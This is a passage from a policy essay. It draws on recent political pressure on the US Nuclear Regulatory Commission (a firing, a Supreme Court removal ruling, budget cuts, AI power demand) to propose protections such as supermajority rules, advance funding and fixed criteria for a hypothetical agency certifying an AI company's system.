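Some critics of the firing wanted more reactors. The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body that promotes nuclear technology, warned that arbitrarily removing commissioners created uncertainty that could delay new plants. Companies that want to build reactors also want a license that courts, investors and neighbors will trust.

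A year later, the Supreme Court made such firings much easier to defend. On June 29, 2026, it held six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that officials who use the president's power must answer to the president, who answers to the voters. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor named the NRC among the agencies likely to lose their independence (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026, *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*).

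The ruling directly concerned only one agency, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes similar protections elsewhere as being on "precarious legal footing". On the same day, the court upheld protection for governors of the Federal Reserve because of its distinct history, but a new AI agency could hardly claim a comparable one.

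Roberts's argument has some force. Voters can vote against a president but cannot remove a commissioner who makes a terrible decision. Elections are a poor check on technical decisions, though, because few people choose a president based on details such as the design of a cooling valve, and the consequences may appear long after that president has left office.

The White House can also influence the NRC by overseeing its rules and proposing its budget. A February 2025 executive order gave the White House budget office oversight of rules from previously independent agencies, including the NRC. In an opinion article for Fierce Network, Stephen Saunders reports that the administration proposed cutting the NRC's 2027 budget by about 8 percent and eliminating nearly 200 jobs. The administration said an "outdated and overly risk-averse" agency was holding back reactors for industries such as AI.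 Saunders believes the real aim is to weaken the NRC, because license fees cover more than 80 percent of its budget. On those figures, an 8 percent cut to a budget of under $1 billion would save taxpayers less than $16 million, if taxpayers and the industry shared the savings in proportion to what they pay.

### AI companies and the demand for power

Guerra and Khlaaf argue that much of this pressure comes from AI companies, which want 5 to 50 gigawatts of additional power by 2028. A large reactor produces about 1 gigawatt and often takes 10 to 20 years to develop, and the United States has completed three reactors this century. Guerra and Khlaaf contend that governments are trying to close this impossible gap by weakening nuclear safety rules, using a supposed AI arms race as justification. They also warn of conflicts of interest when AI companies invest in the firms that will supply their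 power.

There is good evidence for the motive. Executive Order 14300 lists AI among the industries that nuclear energy could power, and Behr (2025), in *White House fires NRC commissioner*, links Hanson's removal to speculation about the president's plans for reactors to supply AI. The conflicts of interest are also real. In January 2022 the NRC rejected an application from the reactor company Oklo because the application lacked safety information. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was Oklo's chairman at the time.

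AI companies seem to have added money and urgency to an existing campaign to reform the NRC. The law behind Part 53 dates from 2019, before the data center boom, and reactor companies had complained about the NRC for decades. Some supporters of reform want nuclear power mainly because it emits little carbon.

The recent changes show that a president and Congress can change the NRC's mission, membership and rules within a few years. They do not prove that the agency has approved an unsafe reactor, since no plant licensed under the new rules has run yet. The Oklo decision suggests that the NRC could refuse a well-connected applicant in 2022, but it is harder to say whether it still could.

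The complaints that the NRC is too strict and that it is too lenient can both be true, since a regulator can be strict about small matters that its rules define precisely and lenient about large ones that need judgment. The NRC demanded an analysis of paint at Vogtle that was barely below the required density, yet it certified NuScale's design while a question about the steam generators was still open.

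### Protecting an AI regulator

The pressure on an AI regulator would be stronger and more direct. AI companies influence nuclear regulation as customers for electricity, but in AI certification they would be the applicants. If Larkfield expected its system to earn $2 billion a month, approval one month sooner would be worth more than twice the NRC's annual budget. The government might also want the system for its own military or economic purposes.

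The NRC's experience gives a rough idea of how long the main protections last.

| Protection | In place since | What weakened it | Time before it weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms, with removal only for cause | 1975 | The firing of 2025, then the 2026 ruling | 50 years |
| A mission separate from promotion | 1975 | The ADVANCE Act, then the 2025 order | 49 years |
| Funding that Congress approves | 1975 | A proposed cut for 2027 | Renewed one year at a time |
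| General design criteria | 1971 | The July 2026 proposal, if the NRC adopts it | 55 years so far |

After half a century, three of these protections came under attack within about two years of one another, and the fourth soon after. All four were vulnerable because the same president and Congress had power over them.

Fixed terms are now the least reliable of the four in the United States. Suppose a five-member AI commission opposes Larkfield's application by three votes to two. If the president can fire two opponents, the remaining members approve it by two to one, and three members may still be a quorum. If the law instead requires four favorable votes regardless of vacancies, the remaining members cannot approve the application until the Senate confirms replacements. The Congressional Research Service thinks that Congress may still impose quorum and supermajority rules, though they could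 make an agency slow or unable to act. With a ban already in place, an agency that cannot act is safer than one that approves too easily. The four-vote rule would not stop a president from threatening commissioners who wanted to keep their jobs.

An AI certifying agency would need to be funded differently from the NRC. Fees work tolerably when 94 reactors pay them, but a new AI agency might have only Larkfield. If the company withdrew its application, the reviewers could lose their salaries, which would give them a reason to please it. Congress could fund the agency ten years in advance or tax large purchases of AI chips, so that the agency's income did not depend on any application. A later Congress could take back the advance funding, but it would have to do so openly. Fee caps like those in Executive Order 14300 would be especially risky, because a company with billions of dollars could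 keep submitting revisions until the regulator's money ran out.

The agency's mandate should cover only safety. Engineers who had to consider Larkfield's value to the economy while judging its monitor would be under pressure to find the monitor good enough. The first complaint about the NRC is partly fair, because refusing a system can lose benefits, but legislators can weigh the benefits of AI when they set the acceptable risk. The agency can then decide whether Larkfield's system meets that limit. Another office could publish estimates of what is lost through delay and argue for changing the limit. The agency should also have to explain every refusal in writing and say what evidence would change its decision, so that outsiders could tell caution from obstruction.

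Fixing the criteria before anyone applies may be the most valuable protection, because legislators would not yet know which company a strict rule would hurt. The NRC often set its criteria later than that. It settled its safety goals after licensing most of the present fleet, and it decided how to treat NuScale's blocking valve midway through the review. AI criteria could not stay fixed for 55 years, since researchers would keep finding new dangers and better tests. The law could let the regulator tighten them at any time but apply a looser rule only to applications filed at least two years after the change. Larkfield could still lobby for an easier standard, but the change would not help its pending application and might help a competitor that applied later.
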